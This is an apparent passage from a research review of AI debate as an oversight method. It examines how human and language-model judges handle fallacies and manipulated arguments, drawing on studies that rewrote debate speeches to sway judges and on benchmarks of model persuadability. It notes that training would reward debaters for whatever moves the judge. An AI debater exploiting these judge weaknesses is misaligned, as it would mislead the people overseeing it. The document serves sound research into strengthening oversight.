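- Training must reach an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but constructs it by a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers.

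Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise correct incentives on average but don't promise a correct verdict in every debate. They also had to repair their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since proposed another protocol.

Nobody has shown that most true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She seems right, since the honest side in those examples also relied on long chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical steps and keep the protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain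 observations. The conclusion that halvetine is safe rests on such observations.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had language models with one to eight billion parameters debate questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, the prover's smaller claims drifted from the original claim and the estimator's guesses stayed near 0.5. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the result doesn't refute the theory. Results from such small models are weak evidence about larger ones, and the experiment included no arguments built to hide a flaw.

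## How well people tell reasonable arguments from fallacies

Prover-estimator debate and many of the simpler formats still end with a human ruling. To rule well on halvetine, a person has to recognise bad uses of an argument form without rejecting the good ones. Researchers have mostly tested this skill with short written dialogues. People do well when a fallacy is obvious and much worse when the speaker disguises it.

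### The Amsterdam experiments

From 1995 to 2008, pragma-dialecticians at the University of Amsterdam ran about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy to find out whether people with no training in argumentation accept the pragma-dialectical rules of discussion. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011) summarise the results in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*.

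Participants read short exchanges between two speakers, A and B, and rated how reasonable B's last remark was from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), with 4 meaning neither. In one exchange, A says that a Ford simply drives better, and B answers that A doesn't know the first thing about cars. In another, A calls his own scientific integrity impeccable, and B replies that A has already been caught twice tampering with results. Both replies are personal attacks, but the second is fair because the argument is about A's integrity.

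The average ratings for nine of the types were:

| Type of move | Fallacy | Sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Shifting the burden of proof | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popular opinion | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| False analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Charge of bias against the other speaker | 3.89 | 5.29 |
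| "You do it too" (*tu quoque*) | 4.45 | 5.29 |

Participants rated the fallacy clearly below its sound counterpart for every type but one. The exception was rejecting a claim because something unwelcome follows from it, which scored 3.92. Its sound counterpart, the *reductio ad absurdum*, rejects a claim because something *false* follows from it, and scored only 4.39. The difference was not statistically significant.

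The *tu quoque* was the only fallacy in the table with an average rating above the midpoint. In one example, A advises B to eat less chocolate, and B points out that A's stomach is growing. Van Eemeren and colleagues find the lenient rating understandable, since people expect speakers to follow their own advice. But the size of A's stomach has no bearing on how chocolate affects B.

Participants disliked bad analogies and bad burden-of-proof moves, but they were lukewarm about the good ones, which scored 4.74 and 4.51. A judge that rated arguments the same way might give Con little credit for a sound comparison with the older migraine drug. The averages don't show how many participants rated a sound move below 4, so they don't give a false-positive rate, the share of sound arguments that people wrongly treat as fallacies.

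Participants also seem to have taken presumptions into account. When the speakers held opposing views and one refused to defend his own, the refusal scored 2.72 if nothing favoured his view in advance and about 3.5 if a presumption did. Both scores are below the midpoint, so participants still expected him to give reasons.

The large gap for arguments from ignorance, 2.56 against 5.56, may not show that people can judge Pro's claim that no trial has found harm. Pragma-dialecticians treat this fallacy as a mistake made at the end of a discussion, when one side takes the other's failure to prove its case as proof of the opposite. The strength of Pro's argument depends instead on how well somebody looked for harm. Participants who recognised the first mistake might still accept six weeks of poor trials as evidence of safety.

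When researchers repeated the experiment on personal attacks in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, people in each country again rated the direct attack as least reasonable, then the charge of bias, then the *tu quoque*. In another test, 56 Dutch pupils rated some remarks themselves and predicted how friends or relatives would rate other remarks. Both sets of ratings followed the same order. *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks* (Garssen, 2008) reports that further tests ruled out the possibility that people disliked the attacks merely for being rude.

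### Personal attacks at home, in politics and in science

The first Amsterdam study of personal attacks also varied the setting. In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), 92 Dutch pupils, most of them 16 or 17, rated 48 dialogues. A third of the dialogues took place at home, a third in politics and a third in science, and three-quarters contained a fallacious attack. The researchers told the pupils that scientists argue to get closer to the truth.

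The pupils judged these attacks most harshly in science and least harshly at home, while their ratings of sound replies hardly changed. They rated direct attacks as unreasonable in every setting, but charges of bias and *tu quoque* replies as unreasonable only in science. Pupils on the more academic school track were slightly harsher on fallacies than the others, and no harsher on sound replies. Good training in argumentation should produce this pattern, though the academic-track pupils were also older and none had taken such a course.

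A debate about halvetine is a scientific discussion, so a judge might be expected to apply these stricter standards. But stricter standards are not always better, as one of the scientific dialogues shows. A doubts that smoking causes cancer and mentions studies that deny it. B refuses to accept this from A because the tobacco industry sponsors A's research. The researchers counted B's reply as a fallacy, so a pupil who rated it unreasonable agreed with the theory.

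It isn't clear that the pupil would be right, because the dialogue leaves open whether A ran any of the studies. If A did, the sponsorship is a good reason to trust those studies less, just as large payments from halvetine's maker would be a reason to trust Dr Lind less. If other people ran them all, B should look at the studies instead of A's funding. Some of the low ratings for charges of bias in science may therefore be the second kind of error a judge can make, which is rejecting a fair objection because of its form.

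The instructions also told the pupils to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. This was sensible, because participants in a trial run had found it confusing not to know. But it meant the pupils didn't have to decide whether the speakers' claims were true, which is a large part of a debate judge's work. The pupils knew that the tobacco industry paid for A's research, while the halvetine judge has only Con's word that the company pays Lind.

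### When the fallacy is in disguise

The Amsterdam researchers deliberately used clear-cut examples because, as Garssen explains, they were testing whether people accept the rules, not whether people can recognise violations. This left open why speakers keep using personal attacks when people dislike them so much, and why listeners so often fail to notice them.

Garssen argues that many personal attacks look like critical questions. "You know nothing about this field" is a fair reply to someone who has claimed to be an expert, but it is a fallacy when the other person has only stated an opinion, because then it serves only to shut him up. His example is a Dutch lawyer who defended a gangster after defending one of the gangster's enemies. When a journalist called this immoral, the lawyer dismissed him on television as a quizmaster who knew nothing about such cases. The journalist had never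 claimed to know the law, but neither the interviewer nor later commentators objected to the lawyer's reply.

The Amsterdam group tested this explanation in two experiments, described in *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012). Participants rated direct attacks presented as critical questions about an appeal to authority as less unreasonable than open ones. The disguised attacks averaged close to 4, the neutral midpoint, whereas open attacks had usually scored about 3.

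Con could use this disguise against Pro by asking, "What does Pro know about livers?" This sounds like the expertise question from Walton's list, but Pro relied on Lind and never claimed to know anything about livers, so Con should ask what Lind knows.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015), in *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, found the same effect with threats. They compared open threats with threats disguised as friendly advice. In one illustration, a woman is kept awake by her neighbour's dog. She could openly threaten to harm the dog, or she could advise the neighbour to stop the barking, since he wouldn't like it if somebody harmed his beloved dog. The advice makes the harm seem to come from someone else.

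| Remark | 93 secondary school pupils | 128 vocational students |
|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| Threat disguised as advice | 4.39 | 3.76 |
| Sound argument from consequences | 5.74 | 5.58 |
| Other sound argument | 5.17 | 5.59 |

Participants still preferred sound arguments to disguised threats, but on average they did not judge the threats unreasonable. *For your own good* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie, 2026) repeated the experiment in China and confirmed the result.

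Some of these middling ratings may be justified. In one dialogue, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a dress she hates, saying it would be a nuisance to look for another lead. This is a threat if the manager decides who gets the part, but it may be honest advice if the director does. We aren't told who decides, so a rating near the middle is reasonable. A debate judge likewise can't tell from the wording alone whether the move is fair.

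Ambiguous wording can hide a fallacy too. In *And then you are left holding the baby!* (2019), van Eemeren and Garssen discuss speakers who defend a factual claim by pointing to the good or bad effects of believing it. The mistake is easy to see in "this research can't be right, because it will lead to discrimination". It is harder to see if the speaker says that people *should not regard* something as true, because this could be a factual claim or advice about what to say. For example, Pro might argue that nobody should regard halvetine as dangerous, since frightened patients would go back to living with migraines. The effect on patients may be a reason to choose one's words carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether halvetine harms the liver.

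People may more easily recognize fallacies that they can check against the transcript. A *straw man* misrepresents what the other side said, so a reader can compare it with the original statement. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), participants read exchanges between two speakers about giving to charity, and found speakers who misrepresented their opponents less trustworthy and less reasonable. If Con said that nobody had measured liver damage in the trials and Pro answered as though Con had called every trial worthless, the judge could spot the distortion without knowing any pharmacology.

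### Do people's judgements follow the evidence?

The Amsterdam ratings measure whether a remark is acceptable in a discussion. Hahn and Oaksford instead studied how convincing people find an argument, and whether that depends on the factors that should matter according to Bayes' rule.

In a 2004 study of the argument from ignorance, Oaksford and Hahn gave participants short conversations about whether a drug had side effects. They varied whether the speaker cited one experiment or fifty, whether the experiments found side effects or found none, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Participants judged how convinced the listener should be.

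The judgements moved in the directions that Bayes' rule predicts. Participants found fifty experiments more convincing than one. They rated arguments based on finding no side effects as somewhat weaker than arguments based on finding some, but did not dismiss the weaker arguments as fallacies. They also took the listener's initial belief into account. In later experiments, Hahn and her colleagues also varied the source, and participants gave more weight to a report from a reliable source than to the same report from a doubtful one.

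Psychologists in this tradition have since tested personal attacks, varying how reliable the source was, how strongly people believed the conclusion beforehand, and whether the attack supported or opposed the conclusion. A Bayesian model of source reliability fitted people's final beliefs very closely. So people seem to use an *ad hominem* to adjust how far they trust the speaker, rather than treating it as simply allowed or forbidden.

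These results are the best evidence that people can recognize a good use of a fallacy-shaped argument, because they rated the same form high or low depending on its content. The Amsterdam results are reasonably consistent with this. An attack on an opponent could break the rules of a critical discussion and still give the judge evidence about that opponent's reliability, so the two groups of researchers may have been measuring different things.

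But a judge can correctly notice which trials are better and still respond too weakly to the good ones. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and raises the probability that halvetine is safe to 0.6 after the poor trials and 0.7 after the good ones. With the figures used earlier, the correct probabilities were 0.54 and 0.90, so this judge would reject a drug that just met a standard of 0.9.

The experimenters also told participants the relevant facts, such as the number of experiments and the quality of the source, whereas a debate judge has to learn them from the debaters.

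### Manipulated debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues came closer to AI debate by asking people to judge whole debates. They took four short detective stories with known solutions, including one about a diamond necklace stolen at a cocktail party. For each story, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story often suspected that person. Each side described the case, then argued for its accusation, then rebutted the other side. The human judges saw only these six speeches, not the story.

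The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal, using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the speaker repeatedly uses one of seven, including the straw man, *post hoc* reasoning, begging the question and the *genetic fallacy*, which judges a claim by where it came from.
- Jargon: the speaker puts ordinary facts into legal or technical language.
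- Verbosity: the speaker makes a longer case with an additional reason.

They applied each technique twice to the side accusing the culprit and twice to the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each story also had one unmanipulated debate, which made 17 debates per story and 68 in all.

Before using a manipulated debate, the researchers showed it to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they wrote a new version. The debates are therefore not a fair sample of fallacious or wordy ones, and the average fallacy might sway judges less. But training an AI debater would select arguments in a similar way, because it rewards whatever moves the judge. The experiment is therefore better evidence of that risk than of how persuasive fallacies usually are.

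In the final sample, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit. Taken together, the four techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Fallacies alone moved them 7.1 points, but only 76 people judged those debates, and the interval of −3.9 to 18.0 is compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large as the estimate. The estimates for the other techniques ranged from 7.2 points for jargon to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant on its own.

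The 8.6-point figure is half the difference between two groups. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the researchers had manipulated that speaker's speeches, and 49.7% of the time when they had manipulated the second speaker's. In the unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so manipulation seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. But only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so this difference may be due to chance.

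Verbosity, the technique with the largest estimated effect, is a doubtful example of manipulation. The longer speeches added another relevant reason, with facts from the story to support it. A judge who finds two good reasons more convincing than one is following the evidence.

A more serious problem for the conclusion about debate is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. If the rewrite added a false dilemma, the opponent's rebuttal did not point it out, because it had been written earlier. The case for debate rests on an opponent who exposes such flaws, but this experiment measured how well judges cope when no one exposes them.

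Even without manipulation, only about half of the judges picked the culprit from the two suspects, which is also close to chance. Style may sway people more easily when they can't tell who is guilty than it would in a debate with a clearer answer.

### Who noticed, and who spoke first

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any biased arguing and which side had done more of it. In the manipulated debates, 88 of 297 people (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and only 33 also picked the right technique. The rates were lower for fallacies, where 18 of 76 people named the side and six picked the technique. However, the questionnaire described fallacies only as a recurring "reasoning shortcut", which would have been hard to recognise.

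False alarms were common. People were almost as likely to report at least some biased arguing after reading an unmanipulated debate (about 49%) as after reading one the researchers had manipulated (55%). Participants judged the whole debate, and any answer above "not at all" counted, so the 49% is not a false-positive rate for particular arguments.

People who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the manipulation may have led people to discount the argument. Another possible explanation is that people rejected a side first, then called it biased when asked.

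Whichever came first, people who correctly named the manipulated side found the culprit about as often as the others did (52% vs. 51% of the time). This makes sense because the manipulated side accused the real culprit in half of the debates, so someone who rejects a side for arguing badly will sometimes reject the truth. People who said they were familiar with the technique did not resist it any better, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

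Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. People found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues read this as an advantage for the first speaker, but their design can't establish that because each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, in both the manipulated and unmanipulated versions. The difference could therefore come from the stories rather than the speaking order. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where the accuser spoke second.

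Story difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. The story with 51% accuracy, about a stolen school trophy, was easy for people who read it in full. On the website that published it, 1,161 readers had voted the thief guilty and only 190 had chosen the innocent suspect. The debate may have made the story harder by putting the wrong accusation first or by leaving out clues. Running each debate in both orders would separate these possibilities.

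### Good uses of the same forms

Liu and colleagues compared fallacies only with plain arguments, not with good arguments of the same form. In an example from their instructions for the genetic fallacy, a speaker says that a forensic procedure's result is discredited simply because the procedure came from a laboratory that insurers funded. In a matched valid argument, the speaker would say that the insurers paid the laboratory only when its results favoured them, which is a concrete reason to expect errors. The researchers acknowledge in the instructions that a source's history matters when it gives such a reason, but they built no debates to test whether judges would then give it weight.

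A judge who ignored every remark about where evidence came from would have resisted this fallacy perfectly, but would also ignore a documented payment to Lind.

The verdicts are also hard to interpret because participants gave only one for the whole debate, and a side that used fallacies might still have been accusing the right person. A participant who chose that side may have been persuaded by the fallacy, or may have recognized it and been convinced by something else.

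A better test would change only the fact in the debate that answers a critical question. For example, Lind would have led the review of five years of blood tests in one version and skimmed the company's summary in the other. If judges can tell the two uses apart, they should side with Pro more often in the first version. The Amsterdam researchers and the Bayesian psychologists made comparisons like this with single remarks and short dialogues, and the good versions earned better ratings. Liu and colleagues used full debates but had no good versions.

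### Checklists for judges

Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges a checklist, though they did not test one. Before reaching a verdict, a judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is logically valid, and how each side answered the other's points. The idea comes from proposals for helping courtroom judges avoid snap decisions, and Liu and colleagues report that such measures have made rulings more consistent across judges.

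More consistent rulings would be useful because training on verdicts works poorly if the winner depends on who is judging. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as they would if a checklist taught all of them to reject arguments from ignorance. They would agree more often about halvetine, and they would all dismiss five years of clean blood tests.

The item on logical validity could cause this. Almost no argument about halvetine is strictly valid, so a judge who took the item literally would reject the careful Lind along with the careless one, while a judge who took it loosely would again be judging whether the argument seemed good.

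Liu and colleagues' procedure gives a small reason to doubt that general criteria screen out fallacies. They had a language model score both sides of every debate out of 30 for qualities that included evidence, logic and responsiveness, and a debate went ahead only if each side scored at least 27. The debates full of fallacies all passed, some perhaps after rewriting. However, a side could lose three points for bad logic and still pass, and a person might apply the criteria differently from a model.

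They also found that people who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. They suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. Nearly all of the benefit came from the necklace story, where the thief's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, people who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, and the others 4 times out of 16. In the story of a missing quarterback, people who relied on it did slightly worse than the others, with 63% right compared with 76%. The advice helps when the decisive clue is physical, but a judge can't know in advance whether it is. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people against manipulation either, since those who did so sided with the manipulated speaker 69% of the time.

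Critical questions would probably make better checklist items, because their answers give the judge the fact that separates a good use of a form from a bad one. For an expert, the question would be "What does her opinion rest on?" For an argument from ignorance, it would be "Would these trials have found the harm?" The disguised attacks suggest also checking whether a person's expertise was part of the argument before a debater questioned it. These items could lead a judge to accept an argument as easily as to reject it, which a list of fallacies can't do.

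The judge would still depend on the debaters for the answers, so a checklist would work best in a format that lets the judge question both sides, as one of Irving and Askell's trials did. To test whether it helps, experimenters would have to give it to only some judges and include sound arguments as well as fallacies, because otherwise a checklist that only made people more suspicious would appear to work.

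## How well language models tell reasonable arguments from fallacies

People are slow and expensive judges, so a language model will often judge AI debates instead. To do this well, it has to label arguments correctly and avoid changing its answer because of bad ones. Researchers usually test these abilities separately, and a model could have either without the other. It might correctly label the citation of a careless Dr Lind as a fallacy and still become more confident that halvetine is safe. Or it might resist every bad citation only because it ignores all experts.

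### What most fallacy tests leave out

Tests of fallacy labelling usually give a model short texts and ask which fallacy each one commits. Some of these tests contain no sound arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 argumentation tasks for language models. One of them asks the model to choose among 13 fallacies, with no option for a sound argument, so it can't measure how often a model mistakes sound arguments for fallacies.

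Other tests include a class of texts labelled "valid" or "none". In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Navyansh Singh, Animesh Pathak and Aarav Singh examined this class in four benchmarks. Two annotators read 183 of its texts and found three valid arguments that used the same schemes as the benchmarks' fallacies. Many of the other texts weren't arguments, including 65% of those from a benchmark called Argotario. The rest were arguments that used none of those schemes.

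This makes the tests too easy. If nearly every text that cites an expert is a fallacious appeal to authority, a model can score well by noticing the mention of an expert, without judging whether the expert is any good. Some of the missing arguments turned up during the making of CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of comments on news articles. Contributors had been asked to write fallacious comments, but experts judged 12 of 237 to be "fallacy-like but valid". The CoCoLoFa paper says that checking for such cases systematically wasn't worth the cost.

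In 2023, Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence wrote a harder test of fourteen arguments, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. Singh and colleagues report that specially trained classifiers and general-purpose models both struggled to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones. But fourteen arguments are too few for a reliable error rate.

### Matched arguments and a control

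Singh and colleagues produced hundreds of such arguments from fallacious comments in CoCoLoFa, which covers eight fallacies, including the appeal to authority, the hasty generalisation and the slippery slope. For each comment, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two arguments meant to be sound, on the same topic and in the same casual style. The matched valid argument used the same scheme as the fallacy, and the *wrong-scheme* argument used a different one. For a comment saying that halvetine must be safe because a talk-show host recommends it, the matched argument might cite a liver specialist, while the wrong-scheme argument might generalise from the records of ten thousand patients.

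The wrong-scheme arguments serve as a control. If a classifier flags the matched arguments only because a machine wrote them, or because careful arguments are harder to classify than careless comments, it should also flag the wrong-scheme arguments. Only a classifier that reacts to the scheme would label the specialist's argument an appeal to authority but not the argument from patient records. A second model removed arguments that did not use their intended scheme or failed in other ways, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments.

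The main classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's valid comments and 58.9% of the matched arguments. It labelled 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy, so it would probably call the argument from patient records a hasty generalisation. A version trained and tested on Reddit comments wrongly flagged 5.7% of the benchmark's valid comments and 62.0% of the matched arguments.

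One weakness of the control is that the wrong-scheme and matched arguments probably differ in more than which scheme they use. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments, far more than the matched ones, although both were supposed to be sound. One reason is that some weren't, since human annotators confirmed only 31 of 40 in a sample. Another may be that Gemini had to make the new scheme recognisable to readers in the wrong-scheme arguments, but had no such instruction for the matched ones. The wrong-scheme arguments therefore probably display their scheme more openly, which fits the conclusion that the classifier reacts to schemes.

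Real comments show the same tendency. After a deliberate search, the annotators had confirmed only 13 matched valid arguments that people had written before the study. ModernBERT flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used other schemes.

### Claude and Qwen on the same arguments

ModernBERT is small, and it may have picked up the benchmark's flaws from its training on CoCoLoFa. In August 2026, Singh and colleagues tested three general-purpose models on the same arguments without training them for the task. They gave each model an argument and the names of the eight fallacies, and it had to choose one of the names or "none". In a second test, the model only had to answer yes or no to whether the argument contained a logical fallacy.

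| Model | Benchmark's valid comments flagged, naming a type | Matched valid arguments flagged, naming a type | Difference when answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (trained) | 16.6% | 58.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

When they had to name a fallacy type, the two Claude models flagged matched arguments about 13 percentage points more often than the benchmark's valid comments, while Qwen showed almost no difference. With the yes-or-no question, all three models flagged matched arguments less often than the valid comments.

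Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the format. A model that has to choose from a list of fallacies tends to pick the one whose scheme matches the argument, and most of the benchmark's valid comments don't match anything on the list. They therefore put more weight on the comparison between matched and wrong-scheme arguments. All three models named the original fallacy more often for matched arguments, by 31 points for Sonnet 5, 46 for Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen.

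The reversal may also mean that the models judge arguments better than the first test suggests. CoCoLoFa covers only eight fallacies, and *ad hominem* isn't one of them, so a comment that insults its opponent could count as valid. A model that flags such a comment as fallacious is right, but the benchmark scores its answer as a false alarm. The matched arguments were written to be sound, so a good judge should flag fewer of them than of ordinary online comments. Whether an argument is fallacious also matters more to a debate judge than what the fallacy is called.

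The study doesn't report how often the three models flagged the original fallacies, so it is hard to say more. If Sonnet 5 caught 90% of them, its flags would have a likelihood ratio of $0.9/0.241\approx3.7$ measured against the benchmark's valid comments, but $0.9/0.376\approx2.4$ against matched arguments. A flag would still be evidence of a fallacy, but weaker evidence than the benchmark implies. Under the same assumption, ModernBERT's ratio would drop from 5.4 to 1.5, making its flags nearly useless on arguments of this kind.

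The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the models had to answer immediately, like Walton's hurried listener, who reacts to a familiar pattern. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model judges arguments when it reasons first.

### How reliable are the labels?

Singh and colleagues had three people judge 72 of the matched arguments to check that the "sound" ones really were sound. A majority found 67 of them valid. ModernBERT still flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa (57%) as fallacies, so bad arguments don't explain its errors. The judges confirmed smaller shares of two types, 78% of the appeals to authority and 67% of the generalisations.

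This check validates the arguments but doesn't show that people judge them better than the models do. The annotators knew what to look for because they saw each argument's scheme and critical question beside it, whereas the models had only a list of fallacy names.

Touché 2026 is a shared task in which research groups compete on the same data. To supply the missing arguments, its organisers selected existing sound arguments that resembled a particular fallacy instead of writing new ones. The CoCoLoFa-trained ModernBERT flagged 26.2% of them. It flagged 16.3% of ordinary valid comments from Reddit, which was also the source of the Touché arguments, and 42.9% of matched arguments built from Reddit comments. Singh and colleagues conclude that an argument can resemble a fallacy without being a correct use of the same scheme, and that such arguments are easier to classify.

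One result fits their account less well. When ModernBERT flagged a Touché argument, it named the fallacy the argument was supposed to resemble only 15% of the time, although there were just eight to choose from. The organisers didn't use Walton's schemes, so they may have had a different kind of resemblance in mind. Wording also affects how often ModernBERT flags an argument. When someone who knew the labels rewrote the same arguments, it flagged 36.6% of them, ten points more than in the original wording. The 58.9% rate for machine-written arguments therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate to expect in real debates.

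Experts don't always agree on the labels either. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts marked every fallacious passage in 1,440 Italian social media posts, using 20 fallacy types. The work took about 380 hours. After each of five rounds, the experts discussed their differences and corrected plain mistakes, but kept any disagreement that remained.

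On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' final scores were 0.62 for finding the fallacious passages and 0.54 for classifying them. Most of the difficulty was in deciding which passages were fallacious, and naming the type added little. The annotators agreed fairly well on *ad hominem* attacks (0.67) and appeals to authority (0.61), less well on false analogies (0.52), and worse on evading the burden of proof (0.43). A model's answer on a burden-of-proof move may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the benchmark's label.

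### Do fallacies change a model's answer?

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested how well models hold on to correct answers when presented with fallacious arguments. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten arguments that use different fallacies to defend the same wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen. One of the arguments for silicon is a hasty generalisation from the fact that sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

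The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends, since it had no correct belief to lose.
2. The model hears the wrong answer as a bare claim, with no argument. If it accepts the claim, the test also ends.
3. The model hears a fallacious argument for the wrong answer and then faces the question again. This happens up to three times, stopping if the model switches.

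The score is the share of questions reaching the third step on which the model still hasn't switched after three rounds. Answers that express uncertainty count as resistance. These are the scores for three of the six models on one of LoFa's four sets of questions, the one on which most models did worst:

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 19% | 65% | 92% |
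| Straw man | 46% | 61% | 86% |
| False dilemma | 54% | 70% | 90% |
| Hasty generalisation | 72% | 79% | 96% |
| Slippery slope | 78% | 81% | 87% |
| Appeal to authority | 81% | 39% | 74% |
| *Ad hominem* | 82% | 70% | 91% |
| False cause | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| Circular reasoning | 89% | 77% | 97% |
| Red herring | 90% | 85% | 97% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models are weakest against fallacies that distract or distort, such as equivocation and the straw man. But that group also includes the red herring, which all three models in the table resisted well. The weaknesses to individual fallacies are clearer. All three Llama models were misled by equivocation, where a word changes its meaning partway through the argument. Larger Llama models did better overall, with average resistance across all questions and fallacies rising from 60% for the smallest to 77% for the largest.

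GPT-4 scored 39% against appeals to authority, the most striking figure for a debate judge, but between 71% and 79% on the other three sets of questions. The models are also old. Shen and colleagues ran the commercial ones between May and July 2025, when GPT-4 was already outdated. DeepSeek-V3, one of the newer models, averaged 89%.

It is also unclear whether a model that switched was fooled by bad logic. Shen and colleagues had another model invent plausible false facts to give the arguments substance, and the arguments mixed these with true facts from Wikipedia. Suppose Pro tells a judge that a review of ten thousand patients found no liver damage, but no such review exists. A judge who is persuaded has trusted false testimony, but may have reasoned well from it. The second step of the test removes questions on which the model accepts a bare claim, but this doesn't show how the model would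 respond to the same claim backed by invented evidence.

Appeals to authority are especially hard to interpret for this reason. If a made-up expert has excellent credentials, the argument may be a correct use of the scheme with a false premise. A better test would also put the same invented facts into a sound argument. If a model switched just as often, the fallacy would have had no additional effect.

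Still, the models' errors in LoFa are harder to excuse than a lay judge's would be, because the models had just answered the question correctly and then abandoned that answer because of a claim from an unknown source. The judge of the halvetine debate starts with no opinion, so trusting a false report would be more understandable.

### Do model judges follow the better argument?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models judge legal disputes after hearing both sides, whereas LoFa's models heard only one. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no accepted right answer. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, covering different models and reasoning settings, then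 decided who should win.

Advocates were assigned sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if a judge responded only to the facts and the law. This was not true of any of the twenty judges. In each judge's most lopsided pair of advocates, the favoured one won between 63% and 91% of the time.

A judge that is hard to sway may have a firm view of the case, or it may be unable to tell which argument is better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. They swapped the order of the parties, and they showed each judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached without hearing any arguments. Here are six of the judges:

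| Judge | Average win rate of favoured advocates | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two tests) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

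GPT-5 nano changed most of its verdicts when the parties swapped places, and it nearly always ruled for a one-sided argument. These results show that it wasn't the most independent judge, although the second column makes it look that way. When given two arguments, it seems to have chosen more or less at random. The first three judges kept most of their verdicts in every test, which suggests that they judged independently.

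Some of the changes after reversing the order are random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer to a case 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree in up to $2\times0.92\times0.08\approx15\%$ of cases, so the 11% of its answers that changed are no evidence that order affects them. The same calculation gives at most 40% for GPT-5 nano, well below the 58% that changed.

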